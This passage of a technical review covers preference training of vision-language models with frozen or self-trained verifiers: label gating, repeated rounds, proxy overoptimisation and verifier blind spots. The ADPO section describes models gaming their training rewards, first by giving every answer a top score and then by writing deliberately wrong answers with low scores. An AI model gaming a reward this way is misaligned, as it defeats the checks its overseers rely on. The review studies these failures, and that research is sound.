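| 40% | 0.87 | 10.2 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 7.1 |

The gain hardly changed between 40% and 70% coverage, so the exact threshold isn't critical. Among the 40% of pairs with the lowest chosen scores, the chosen answer was correct only about one time in ten, so discarding them did little harm. Below 40% coverage, gating starts to remove mostly good pairs. These gains are on practised questions, though, and the best coverage for new questions could differ.

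### Held-out results

Lin also compared gating with other ways of handling unreliable labels. All runs used the same learner and verifier, and the table gives accuracy on the 200 held-out MMMU questions.

| Training | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| DPO on all pairs | 50.5% |
| Robust DPO | 52.0% |
| DPO weighted by confidence | 52.4% |
| DPO with two thresholds | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers of gated pairs | 53.1% |
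| DPO on gated pairs | 54.0% |
| DPO on gated pairs, ordered by the answer key | 54.8% |

Robust DPO keeps every pair and changes the loss to allow for reversed labels. If L is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair and L′ is the loss with its labels swapped, the robust loss is

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε),

where ε is the assumed share of reversed labels. Lin set it to 0.1. If labels really are reversed at random with probability ε, the average of this loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels, because the contributions from L′ cancel.

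At the start of training, the gradient of L′ is the negative of the gradient of L, so robust DPO multiplies every pair's gradient by 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.25, and the direction of the first step doesn't change. The correction takes effect later. With β = 0.1, ordinary DPO gives a pair that the learner ranks against its label (Δ = −30) 20 times the weight of a pair that it ranks correctly by the same margin (Δ = 30). Robust DPO gives it about six times the weight, which limits the influence of suspicious labels. But the correction assumes that every pair has a right order, and it can do little about pairs in which both answers are wrong.

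Confidence weighting multiplies each pair's loss by a weight w that rises with the verifier's confidence:

−w log σ(βΔ).

Gating is the special case where w is 0 or 1. The two-threshold rule sets separate conditions for the chosen and rejected answers.

Lin points out that the results improve with the quality of the supervision, but neighbouring methods differ by only one to three questions out of 200. Even the 3.5-point gap between gated and unfiltered DPO is only seven questions, or about 1.3 standard errors if training changes the results on 15% of questions. The table therefore supports gating only together with other evidence, such as gated training beating unfiltered training in all six combinations of learner and verifier.

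A second benchmark gave a similar result. Lin trained on 600 ScienceQA questions with images and held out 300.

| ScienceQA | All pairs | Gated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Change on self-training prompts, in points | +5.1 | +7.0 |
| Change on held-out questions, in points | −1.2 | +2.3 |
| Chosen-response precision | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Preference reversals | 10.8% | 5.4% |

The held-out difference is again 3.5 points, about 1.6 standard errors under the same assumption. ScienceQA is much easier than MMMU, so the benefit of gating doesn't seem to depend on college-level questions.

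Gating also reduces the number of pairs, so it might help simply because the model trains on fewer bad labels, whichever pairs are removed. The gains on self-training prompts count against this explanation. Unfiltered training gained 3.8 points on these prompts, while training on 60% of the scored pairs gained 10.8, close to the 11.5 from correct labels. Less training wouldn't by itself produce a larger gain on prompts the model had practised. The comparison of precision at equal coverage is also evidence against this explanation, since both rules kept the same number of pairs but only one improved the labels.

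Gating also improved the update itself, raising gradient fidelity from 0.29 to 0.42 for Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU. With Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini-2.5-Pro, fidelity rose from 0.38 to 0.66, and the cosine with the held-out direction stayed positive throughout training, although it fell from 0.22 to 0.14. On MathVista, where unfiltered training had already succeeded, gating still raised fidelity from 0.76 to 0.86.

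### Better labels or better questions

Gating changes which questions the model trains on as well as the average quality of the labels. Lin's runs with the answer key help separate the two effects. At face value, changing the questions added 3.6 points (from 51.2% with correct labels on all pairs to 54.8% with correct labels on the gated pairs), while correcting the verifier's remaining mistakes on the gated pairs added only 0.8.

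One possible reason is that gating should remove many of the prompts with no correct candidate, where even an answer key has no correct response to select. Gating may also favour questions near the limit of the learner's ability, or questions on a few subjects that the learner can learn from a small sample. Lin's experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, and the differences again amount to a few questions.

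*MM-DataLoop* (2026) reports two filtering results from ordinary fine-tuning of vision-language models, which uses single answers instead of pairs. Removing the 31% of examples that a verifier confidently flagged as wrong raised the average over five benchmarks by 0.42 points. In an earlier step, removing eight whole subsets of one dataset raised MathVista by 3.15 points and MMMU by 1.72. Choosing data by its source helped more than checking individual labels, but the two filters were applied in successive recipes, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

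### How bad the rejected answer should be

Gating does not determine which answer to reject. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a conflict in the literature between methods that maximise the contrast between the two answers and methods that minimise it.

The most direct test on vision-language models is in *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which divided an existing set of pairs into four equal groups by the estimated gap between the two answers and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each group separately. It estimated the gap in two ways, from CLIP scores and from the probabilities that a LLaVA model gave the answers. The table shows the share of responses on Object HalBench that mentioned an object not in the image. This share was 54.7% before training.

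| Group of pairs | Gap estimated by CLIP | Gap estimated by LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| Second quarter | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Third quarter | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Largest gaps | 52.7% | 46.3% |

Pairs with small gaps, as estimated by CLIP, improved the learner far more than pairs with large ones. Gaps estimated by LLaVA showed no clear trend, and on a second benchmark, AMBER, the third quarter of pairs worked best. Qiu and colleagues conclude that moderately small gaps work best. They suggest that the smallest-gap group contains more mislabelled pairs, an explanation that fits some of their results better than others.

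In this experiment, the rejected answers came from deliberate damage, such as a weakened image or an inserted error. Most pairs were therefore in the right order whatever the gap, and a small gap mainly meant that the error was subtle. In the self-improvement loop, the same verifier determines both the order and the gap, so a small gap also means a less reliable label. That may be why small gaps look good in this experiment but bad in the image-generation study.

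Qiu and colleagues recommend reweighting the pairs instead of discarding the easy ones. They multiply β by a factor between 1 and 2 that is larger for pairs with larger gaps. At the start of training, a factor of 2 doubles an easy pair's effect on the gradient, but that effect also fades sooner. With their β of 0.2, it drops below that of a pair with a factor of 1 once Δ exceeds about 4.4, so differences the model has already learned soon have little influence on training.

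Ordinary DPO on these pairs cut the hallucination figure to 43.3% but lowered accuracy on SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, from 66.1% to 57.8%. With reweighting, hallucination fell to 39.7% and SEED-Bench accuracy to 64.8%. Removing 10% to 50% of the easiest pairs also reduced hallucination, to between 38.3% and 42.7%, but lowered SEED-Bench accuracy to 52% or less.

A text-only method, *ξ-DPO* (2026), likewise reduces the weight of pairs that the learner already separates widely. The best cut-off varied between datasets, and a poor choice on one of them caused repetitive text. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that selecting pairs by their difficulty under DPO's implicit reward works better than selecting them by margin. Both methods use the learner's probabilities to judge how much it can still learn from a pair, which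 a verifier's margin doesn't measure.

### Why the worst candidate may teach little

The mathematics of DPO suggests that making a bad rejected answer even worse should have little effect. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, assume that the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l. They show that the model with the lowest DPO loss is then

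π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^{1/β}.

An answer gains probability if it is chosen more often than it is rejected. Candidate D, which gives the March figure alone, is almost never chosen, so its ratio of chosen to rejected appearances is already near zero. Replacing D with nonsense would do little to change the learner's preference between 30 and 25, which depends on how often each of those answers is chosen and rejected. If the pairing rule always rejects the worst candidate, the near miss B may hardly ever be rejected.

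Pan and colleagues tested the choice of pairs on an 8-billion-parameter language model. They ranked five answers to each prompt with a reward model, then varied either the preferred or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers to general requests and corrects for length.

| Comparison | Effect on AlpacaEval 2, in points |
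|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, similar gap | +7.1 and +8.7 |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | +0.8 and +1.4 |

This supports filtering on the chosen answer rather than on the margin. The evidence is weaker for questions with definite answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, better chosen answers added only 0.7 and 2.8 points. The best answers in this study could also come from other models, whereas a learner in the loop can train on nothing better than its own best candidate.

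*M3PO* (2025) picks the candidate that best matches the image as the chosen answer. As the rejected answer, it picks one that scores much worse but that the learner was about as likely, or more likely, to write. On the bicycle chart, this could mean rejecting B instead of D if the learner often answers 25. Suppressing a frequent mistake should help more than suppressing a rare one, but the method depends on the verifier to detect when a confident, plausible answer is wrong.

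*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a text-only study, compared 21 ways of forming pairs from large numbers of answers. Training worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average, and the usual rule of rejecting the very worst answer did less well as the number of samples grew. This is a reason not to pair the best answer with the worst in systems that sample hundreds of answers, but it hardly applies to those that sample four. If the scores are normally distributed, the worst of four answers is on average only about one standard deviation below the mean, and the worst of 32, the number that Yu and colleagues sample, is about two below.

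### What the rejected answers add

If the quality of the chosen answers matters most, a developer might fine-tune on them alone and drop the rejected ones. In Lin's comparison, this reached 53.1%, against 54.0% for DPO on the same pairs, a difference of two questions. Pan and colleagues found the two methods nearly equal when the chosen answers stayed fixed and the model kept generating new answers to reject. With their larger dataset, fine-tuning scored 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 37.6%. They also derived this near-equality mathematically for small β.

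*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, the clinical-summary study, found a much larger difference. GPT-4o judged 11.6% of the original model's claims unsupported by the patient's records. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries reduced this to 10.0%, and DPO to 6.4%. All the summaries came from the model itself, as in the loop, so the model had relatively little to learn from imitating them. A long summary also contains many claims, and comparing it with a worse one gives the model information about which kinds of claim to avoid.

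The same study has the best-controlled test of pair selection. The researchers changed the selection rule but kept the same 1,513 prompts, candidates and training settings. They trained three models for each rule. The gap in the table is how many more unsupported claims, on average, the verifier found in the rejected summary than in the chosen one.

| Selection rule | Gap in the training pairs | Unsupported claims after training |
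|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 4.28 | 7.4% |
| Without controls on coverage and repetition | 4.75 | 8.6% |
| Without limits on flagged errors | 4.30 | 7.1% |
| Random pairs and labels | 0.08 | 10.2% |

The rule with the widest gap gave worse summaries than the full rule. Without the controls, the chosen summaries made on average 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones, so part of the wider gap came from saying less. Models trained on these pairs also repeated themselves about five times as much. Training on random pairs gave the worst summaries, which shows that the verifier's choices mattered.

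The third row gives less support for gating. The full rule allowed at most two flagged claims in the chosen summary and required at least one strongly flagged claim in the rejected one. Removing these limits made no clear difference under GPT-4o's judgement, but 82% of the pairs stayed the same, and the chosen summaries still averaged only 0.7 flagged claims. The best of eight candidates usually met the limit anyway. On MMMU, the learner often had no correct candidate, so a threshold on the chosen answer could remove far more pairs.

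## Repeated rounds and verifiers that are retrained

Better pairs improve a single round of training, but developers often want to run several. In each new round, the frozen verifier scores answers from a learner trained on its earlier verdicts. Neither of the two vision-language studies with several rounds reports the verifier's accuracy after each round, so most of the evidence about whether a frozen verifier stays good enough is indirect.

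### Gains that shrink

In June, Lin trained Qwen3-VL-2B on MathVista for three rounds of 500 DPO steps each, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the frozen verifier. Before the second and third rounds, the updated learner generated new candidates and the verifier scored them, so each round trained on new pairs. Lin ran all three rounds twice, with different seeds.

| MathVista accuracy | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
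|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chain | 46.5% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Second chain | 46.5% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| Mean | 46.5% | 51.5% | 56.0% | 58.0% |

Both chains improved in every round, so the verifier was apparently still useful to a learner that had already gained 9.5 points. But the test had only 200 questions, which Lin doesn't describe as held out, and the third-round gain was only four questions. In the same paper, five single-round runs with this learner and verifier averaged 55.1%, almost as high as the chains after two rounds. Extra rounds may therefore have added less than they appear to in the table. A single run of 1,500 steps on the first round's pairs would have been a useful control.

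Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for up to five rounds. Their verifier is mostly frozen, since CLIP carries 90% of the weight.

| After round | Average of 12 scores | Average without the two CHAIR scores | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 66.6 | 66.3 | 48.8% |
| 1 | 71.0 | 68.6 | 26.6% |
| 2 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.2 | 69.2 | 19.0% |
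| 5 | 72.4 | 69.2 | 18.3% |

The first round produced about three-quarters of the total gain. After the third round, the learner still named fewer absent objects, but its other scores had stopped rising. This may be because CLIP scores how well a caption matches a picture, which provides little training signal for answering questions. Another possible reason is that every round used the same prompts.

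The verifier's scores also became less informative. The average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers fell from 0.033 in the first round to 0.025 in the second, then stayed near 0.026. If CLIP's errors are as large as before, a smaller gap means more pairs will be in the wrong order.

### Losing direction within a round

The verifier's labels can become less useful within a single round. Lin measured gradient fidelity, the cosine between the verifier's update and the correct one, during a single run with Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini-2.5-Pro on MMMU. It fell from 0.38 at the start to 0.34 after a quarter of training, 0.29 at the halfway point and 0.24 at the end.

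The pairs were presumably the same throughout, so new mistakes by the verifier can't explain the decline. The DPO weights may explain it, since they reduce the influence of pairs the learner has already fitted and increase the influence of mislabelled pairs that conflict with the rest of its training. When Lin kept only pairs with a high-scoring chosen answer, fidelity fell more slowly, from 0.66 to 0.58, which fits this explanation. The evidence comes from a single combination of learner and verifier, though.

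A new round resets these weights if the developer also resets the reference model, because every pair then starts with Δ = 0. Zhou and colleagues reset the reference model after each round. The drawback is that this also removes the penalty for moving away from the original learner.

### How a rising score can hide falling accuracy

A model trained against an imperfect measure of quality can keep scoring higher on that measure while its real quality starts to fall. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) describe this as overoptimisation of a proxy. They call it a modern form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Researchers first studied the effect with separately trained reward models. DPO doesn't train one, but the verifier's choices still define an implicit reward, which can also be overoptimised.

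The formula for the best model shows how rounds add to the problem. If each round reaches its optimum and the next round uses the result as its reference, every round multiplies an answer's probability by e^{r/β} and rescales. With a frozen verifier, r is the same each time, so after n rounds

π_n(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(n r(x, y)/β).

Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with a penalty ten times weaker. 

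In this example, 40% of the learner's answers are correct, 50% contain a mistake that the verifier recognises, and 10% contain a mistake that it doesn't. The verifier scores these answers 0.9, 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. With β = 0.5, the formula gives the following results.

| Rounds | Correct | Unrecognised mistake | Average verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 62% | 19% | 0.79 |
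| 2 | 69% | 26% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 68% | 31% | 0.92 |
| 5 | 59% | 40% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.96 |

Training first removes the mistakes that the verifier can detect, which greatly improves accuracy. After that, it can raise the verifier's score only by replacing right answers with wrong ones that the verifier scores slightly higher. The average score rises in every round, even when accuracy falls.

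Real training is less extreme because rounds stop well short of the optimum and DPO learns from the order of the scores, not their size. Accuracy would also keep rising in this example if the verifier gave the unrecognised mistake 0.8 instead of 1.0. But accuracy could still fall after two or three good rounds, and the verifier's average score would not show it.

### Blind spots in stronger learners

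In that example, the verifier's blind spot stays the same while the learner produces more answers that fall within it. The blind spot may also grow. Rajput and colleagues measured the blind-spot rate, the share of a learner's wrong answers that the verifier accepts, for text-only Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on GSM8K. The verifier was always GPT-4o-mini, which received each problem and solution but not the correct answer.

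It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the model with 0.5 billion parameters (95% interval 8–17%) and 55% of those from the model with 14 billion (44–66%). The differences among the three largest models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, were within the noise.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that stronger models make subtler mistakes. Question difficulty may also matter, because the questions a strong model still gets wrong are harder on average, and the verifier may not be able to solve them either. Faulty answer keys could contribute too, since they account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

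A verifier can have a higher blind-spot rate on the large model than on the small one and still accept fewer wrong answers from it. If the small model were wrong 60% of the time and the large one 10%, the verifier would accept about seven wrong answers in every hundred answers from the small model and between five and six from the large one. But it would detect fewer than half of the large model's remaining mistakes, so the loop could do little to correct the others.

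The comparison is between separate models, not stages of one model's training. DPO could raise the rate faster than increasing model size does, because it selects for answers the verifier accepts. No experiment seems to have measured how the rate changes from round to round in a vision-language learner.

A stronger verifier can accept fewer wrong answers but still reject many correct ones. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of a 7-billion-parameter model's mistakes, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected roughly one correct answer in seven. In a loop with a threshold for the chosen answer, this strictness would leave fewer usable pairs.

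### An error rate that stayed near 3%

Rajput and colleagues also ran a training loop, in which a cheap model answers each question and a stronger teacher model replaces any answer the verifier rejects. The cheap model then trains on the teacher's corrections by ordinary fine-tuning instead of DPO. The loop is meant to save money by using the teacher less often.

When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier for a 7-billion-parameter learner, it estimated in every round that about 3% of the answers users would receive were wrong. The true error rate was between 14% and 32%, while the rate for a system without any training stayed near 13%. The loop had made the learner worse, and none of the verifier's figures showed this.

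The harm itself probably came more from the fine-tuning than from the verifier. The corrections covered only the hardest questions and were in the teacher's style, and in some runs training eventually broke the learner's output format. The fine-tuning failed with every teacher Rajput and colleagues tried, on both learners they trained. They used one seed per run, so the path from 14% to 32% might look different in a repeat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about DPO but good evidence about monitoring, because the gap between 3% and the true rate is too large for differences between seeds to explain.

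That figure stayed low because training on corrections reduces only the mistakes that the verifier catches. Let q be the learner's error rate and b the verifier's blind-spot rate, the share of those errors that it misses. The share of all answers that are wrong and reach users unnoticed is then q × b. If nothing else changes, this share stays at its initial value, q₀b₀, however many rounds follow.

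Rajput and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a small classifier, because none of their language models improved. They made the verifier approve everything in a region of inputs, and ran eight rounds with 20 seeds.

| Simulated loop | True error rate at the end |
|---|---|
| No training | 33% |
| Training on the accepted answers and the corrections | 30% |
| Training on the corrections only | 25% |
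| Perfect verifier | 0% |

The error rate fell below q₀b₀ (33%) because some of what the classifier learned from corrections carried over to the blind region. It fell less when the classifier also trained on accepted answers, since some of those were wrong. The DPO loop is more like the second case, because it reinforces whatever the verifier ranks first.

Two remedies helped in the simulation. Requiring approval from four verifiers with independent blind regions reduced the error rate to 14%. Checking a random 40% of items against the truth reduced it only to 22%, because most of the checks fell outside the blind region. Real verifiers are unlikely to have independent blind regions, so the 14% figure is probably too optimistic.

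### The gap between solving and verifying

According to another theory of the plateau, a model can improve itself because it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, and progress slows as that gap closes, even if the verifier's errors don't grow.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this idea into equations. Let U_s be the learner's uncertainty about a typical answer of its own, measured as the average negative log-probability. Let U_v be the same quantity for the answer that it selects from several candidates after scoring them itself. Lower values stand for greater ability, and the gap is G = U_s − U_v. They assume that both quantities fall at rates proportional to the part of the gap that training can still use:

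dU_s/dt = −a_s k(G − G_∞)

dU_v/dt = −a_v k(G − G_∞)

Here t is training time, k is a positive constant, and G_∞ is the gap at which progress stops. The learner improves faster than its selections do, so a_s is greater than a_v. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, whose solution is an exponential decay:

G(t) = G_∞ + (G_0 − G_∞) e^{−k(a_s − a_v)t}.

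The learner's total improvement is then

U_s(0) − U_s(∞) = (G_0 − G_∞) × a_s/(a_s − a_v).

This formula gives a reason not to freeze the verifier. If the selected answers never improve, a_v is zero, and the learner can gain only the usable part of the original gap. If they improve half as fast as the learner, the learner gains twice as much. A frozen verifier can still select better answers when the learner writes better candidates, so a_v need not be zero, but the verifier can't add to the gap by becoming a better judge.

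The experiments used text models, fine-tuned them on selected answers, and used the learner as its own verifier. Exponential curves fitted ten epochs of uncertainty measurements well, with R² above 0.9 for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. This is an easy test, because the training loss was U_v itself and most smooth declines look roughly exponential over ten data points. Lin's two chains fit the pattern less well, since their gains of 5.0, 4.5 and 2.0 points don't shrink by a constant factor. Lin sensibly doesn't fit a curve to so few data points.

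Uncertainty is also a poor measure of correctness. A learner that wrongly becomes certain that the March bar stands at 65 has still lowered its uncertainty. In these experiments accuracy also rose, from 30% to 45% on MATH for Phi-4-mini, but it was measured on the training questions.

Sun and colleagues also tested outside help, by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

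| | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after self-improvement alone | 45.1% | 49.2% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3's accuracy | 60.5% | 60.5% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Change from adding its answers, in points | +1.2 | +3.4 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

Answers from an outside model, DeepSeek-V3, helped where it was well ahead of what the learners could reach alone, but did not help where they had nearly caught up. Whether the answers came early, late or evenly through training made little difference. A frozen verifier may also become less useful as the learner catches up with it, although DeepSeek-V3 supplied answers here, not verdicts.

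### A guarantee about confidence

If a frozen verifier limits progress, the obvious alternative is to let the learner judge itself. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated rounds of self-judgement can be stable. In their model, the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current learner gives it, and each round uses a form of DPO with the previous learner as reference.

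One measure of a learner's uncertainty is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of the learner's most likely answer to a prompt. The value for the untrained learner is κ₀. If an answer has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its probability is about 0.005, so 1/p is about 190. When κ₀ is high and there are few samples, a single round can fail with any algorithm.

Repetition removes this dependence on the starting point. Let N be the number of pairs in each round and n the number of rounds. The share of prompts on which the final learner gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

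(1/(γδ√N)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(Nc))^{(n−1)/2}].

Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting point, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Across all prompts and rounds, the constant c is the lowest probability that the learner assigns to its most likely answer, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely one.

Both constants must stay above zero throughout training, so the theorem partly assumes the stability it is meant to explain. It also assumes that the learner can represent the best model for each round.

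The more serious limit is that the bound does not involve correctness. With the learner's log-probability as the reward, the best model after one round is proportional to π_0^{1 + 1/β}. Raising the probabilities to this power makes the most likely answer even more likely but never changes which answer that is. Suppose the learner answers the bicycle question with 25 in 50% of cases, with the correct 30 in 40% and with 15 in 10%. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Over three rounds, the share of 25 rises to 60%, then 71%, then 86%, while the share of the correct answer falls to 14%.

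Self-judgement of this kind helps when the learner's most likely answer is usually right, because the learner then gives that answer more reliably. Fu and colleagues therefore explain why self-rewarding converges, but their theorem can't show that it converges on correct answers. The learner needs another source of information about which answers are correct.

### A judge that trains itself

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, retrain only the judge, not the answering model. They start from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and use it to build comparisons in which they know, or believe they know, which answer is better.

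- For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. The most common answer becomes the better one, provided that at least five responses agree, and a random different answer becomes the worse one.
- For captions and other long answers, the model rewrites one of its own responses to include mistakes, such as a wrong number or colour. The unaltered response counts as better.

The current judge then compares each pair in both orders and writes out its reasoning. Lin, Hu and colleagues keep the reasoning only if it leads to the expected verdict in both orders, and fine-tune the judge on it. They repeat this four times.

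| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Iteration 1 | 45.2% | 51.9% |
| Iteration 2 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Iteration 3 | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| Iteration 4 | 53.8% | 53.9% |

The gain was large on the first benchmark and modest on the second, where reasoning accuracy rose from 51.7% to 53.1%. The researchers also used these benchmarks to decide when to stop, so the final scores are slightly inflated. On captions of more varied images, the judge's accuracy fell from 58% to 52%.

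Inserted errors are a fairly reliable training signal for the judge, because a deliberate mistake usually makes a caption worse. Majority answers are less reliable. If the model usually misreads the March bar as 65, then 25 will be the most common answer, and the judge will learn to prefer it to the correct answer, 30.

Majority answers worked better than the datasets' own answer keys, by around 9% on the two most relevant categories. This was partly because they yielded more training examples, but they still did better when the number of examples was equal. Lin, Hu and colleagues suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, so matching the answer key doesn't guarantee good reasoning to train on.

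The retrained judge clearly beat its untrained version, the natural control, on benchmarks for judges. But neither judge was used to train a learner, so the experiment can't show whether retraining the judge would improve the loop.

### Learning to answer and to verify together

ADPO, the method in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, trains one model both to answer questions and to verify its own answers. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. Despite its name, ADPO uses reinforcement learning, not DPO. It samples eight responses per question and checks each against the known answer, so both answering and scoring are trained with ground-truth labels.

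Even with labels, the two simplest designs failed. In one, the model earned a reward whenever its score agreed with the answer key about whether an answer was right. Most answers were right, so high scores usually earned the reward. Within 17 training steps, the model gave nearly every answer a score of 1, and its scores no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The other design added the reward for answering to the reward for verifying. The model then learned to write an obviously wrong answer and give it a low score. On a question it would get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt might earn an average of 0.3 for answering and 0.5 for verifying, or 0.8 in total. A deliberately wrong answer with a low score reliably earns 1, all of it for verifying.

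ADPO replaces the first reward with a ranking reward. Within each group of eight responses, it compares every correct response with every incorrect one. Each response's reward is the share of its comparisons in which the correct response has the higher score. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is no ranking reward. To stop the deliberate mistakes, ADPO applies the answer reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the ranking reward only to the tokens of the score.

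The paper reports gains of 2.8 points on MathVista and 1.4 on MMMU for a model based on Qwen2-VL-7B. At test time the model writes several answers and returns the one it scores highest, so better selection may account for part of these gains. The comparison includes the untrained base model as a judge of finished answers. This judge is frozen, but it does not supply the training signal. ADPO never uses the model's own verdicts to train its answers. This protects the answers from drift in the verdicts, but the method therefore needs an answer key, which the frozen-verifier loop is supposed to do without.

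### Falling behind or drifting together

| Verifier | What changes it | Tie to the truth | Comparison with a frozen verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A tenth of the weight is on the learner's own probabilities | CLIP's training on images and captions | Each part of the score alone |
| Lin, Hu and colleagues | Fine-tuning on its own filtered verdicts | Majority answers and inserted errors | Its untrained version, on benchmarks for judges |
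| ADPO | Joint training with the answers | An answer key | The base model, as a selector of finished answers |

Over repeated rounds, a frozen verifier's mistakes stay the same while the learner's change, so a growing share of the learner's remaining errors may be ones the verifier can't detect. Retraining the verifier could in principle prevent this, but the verifier and the learner can also develop the same errors. If both come to misread the March bar as 65, their agreement rises and nothing inside the training loop reveals the mistake.

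Zhou and colleagues' comparison of scores comes closest to a direct test of changing and frozen scores. The learner's own probabilities, which change during training, worked better for the smaller LLaVA model, while CLIP, which is frozen, worked better for the larger one. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. This weakly favours combining a changing score with a fixed one, although CLIP and a learner's probabilities differ in much more than whether they change.

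A fairer test would start with two identical verifiers and retrain only one of them between rounds. Researchers would use each verifier to train a copy of the same learner on the same prompts, and after each round they would measure the two blind-spot rates on labelled answers from the current learners. Retraining the verifier could help only if the frozen verifier causes the plateau in repeated rounds. Without this test, it is hard to tell whether the cause is instead reused prompts or a learner near the limit of its ability.
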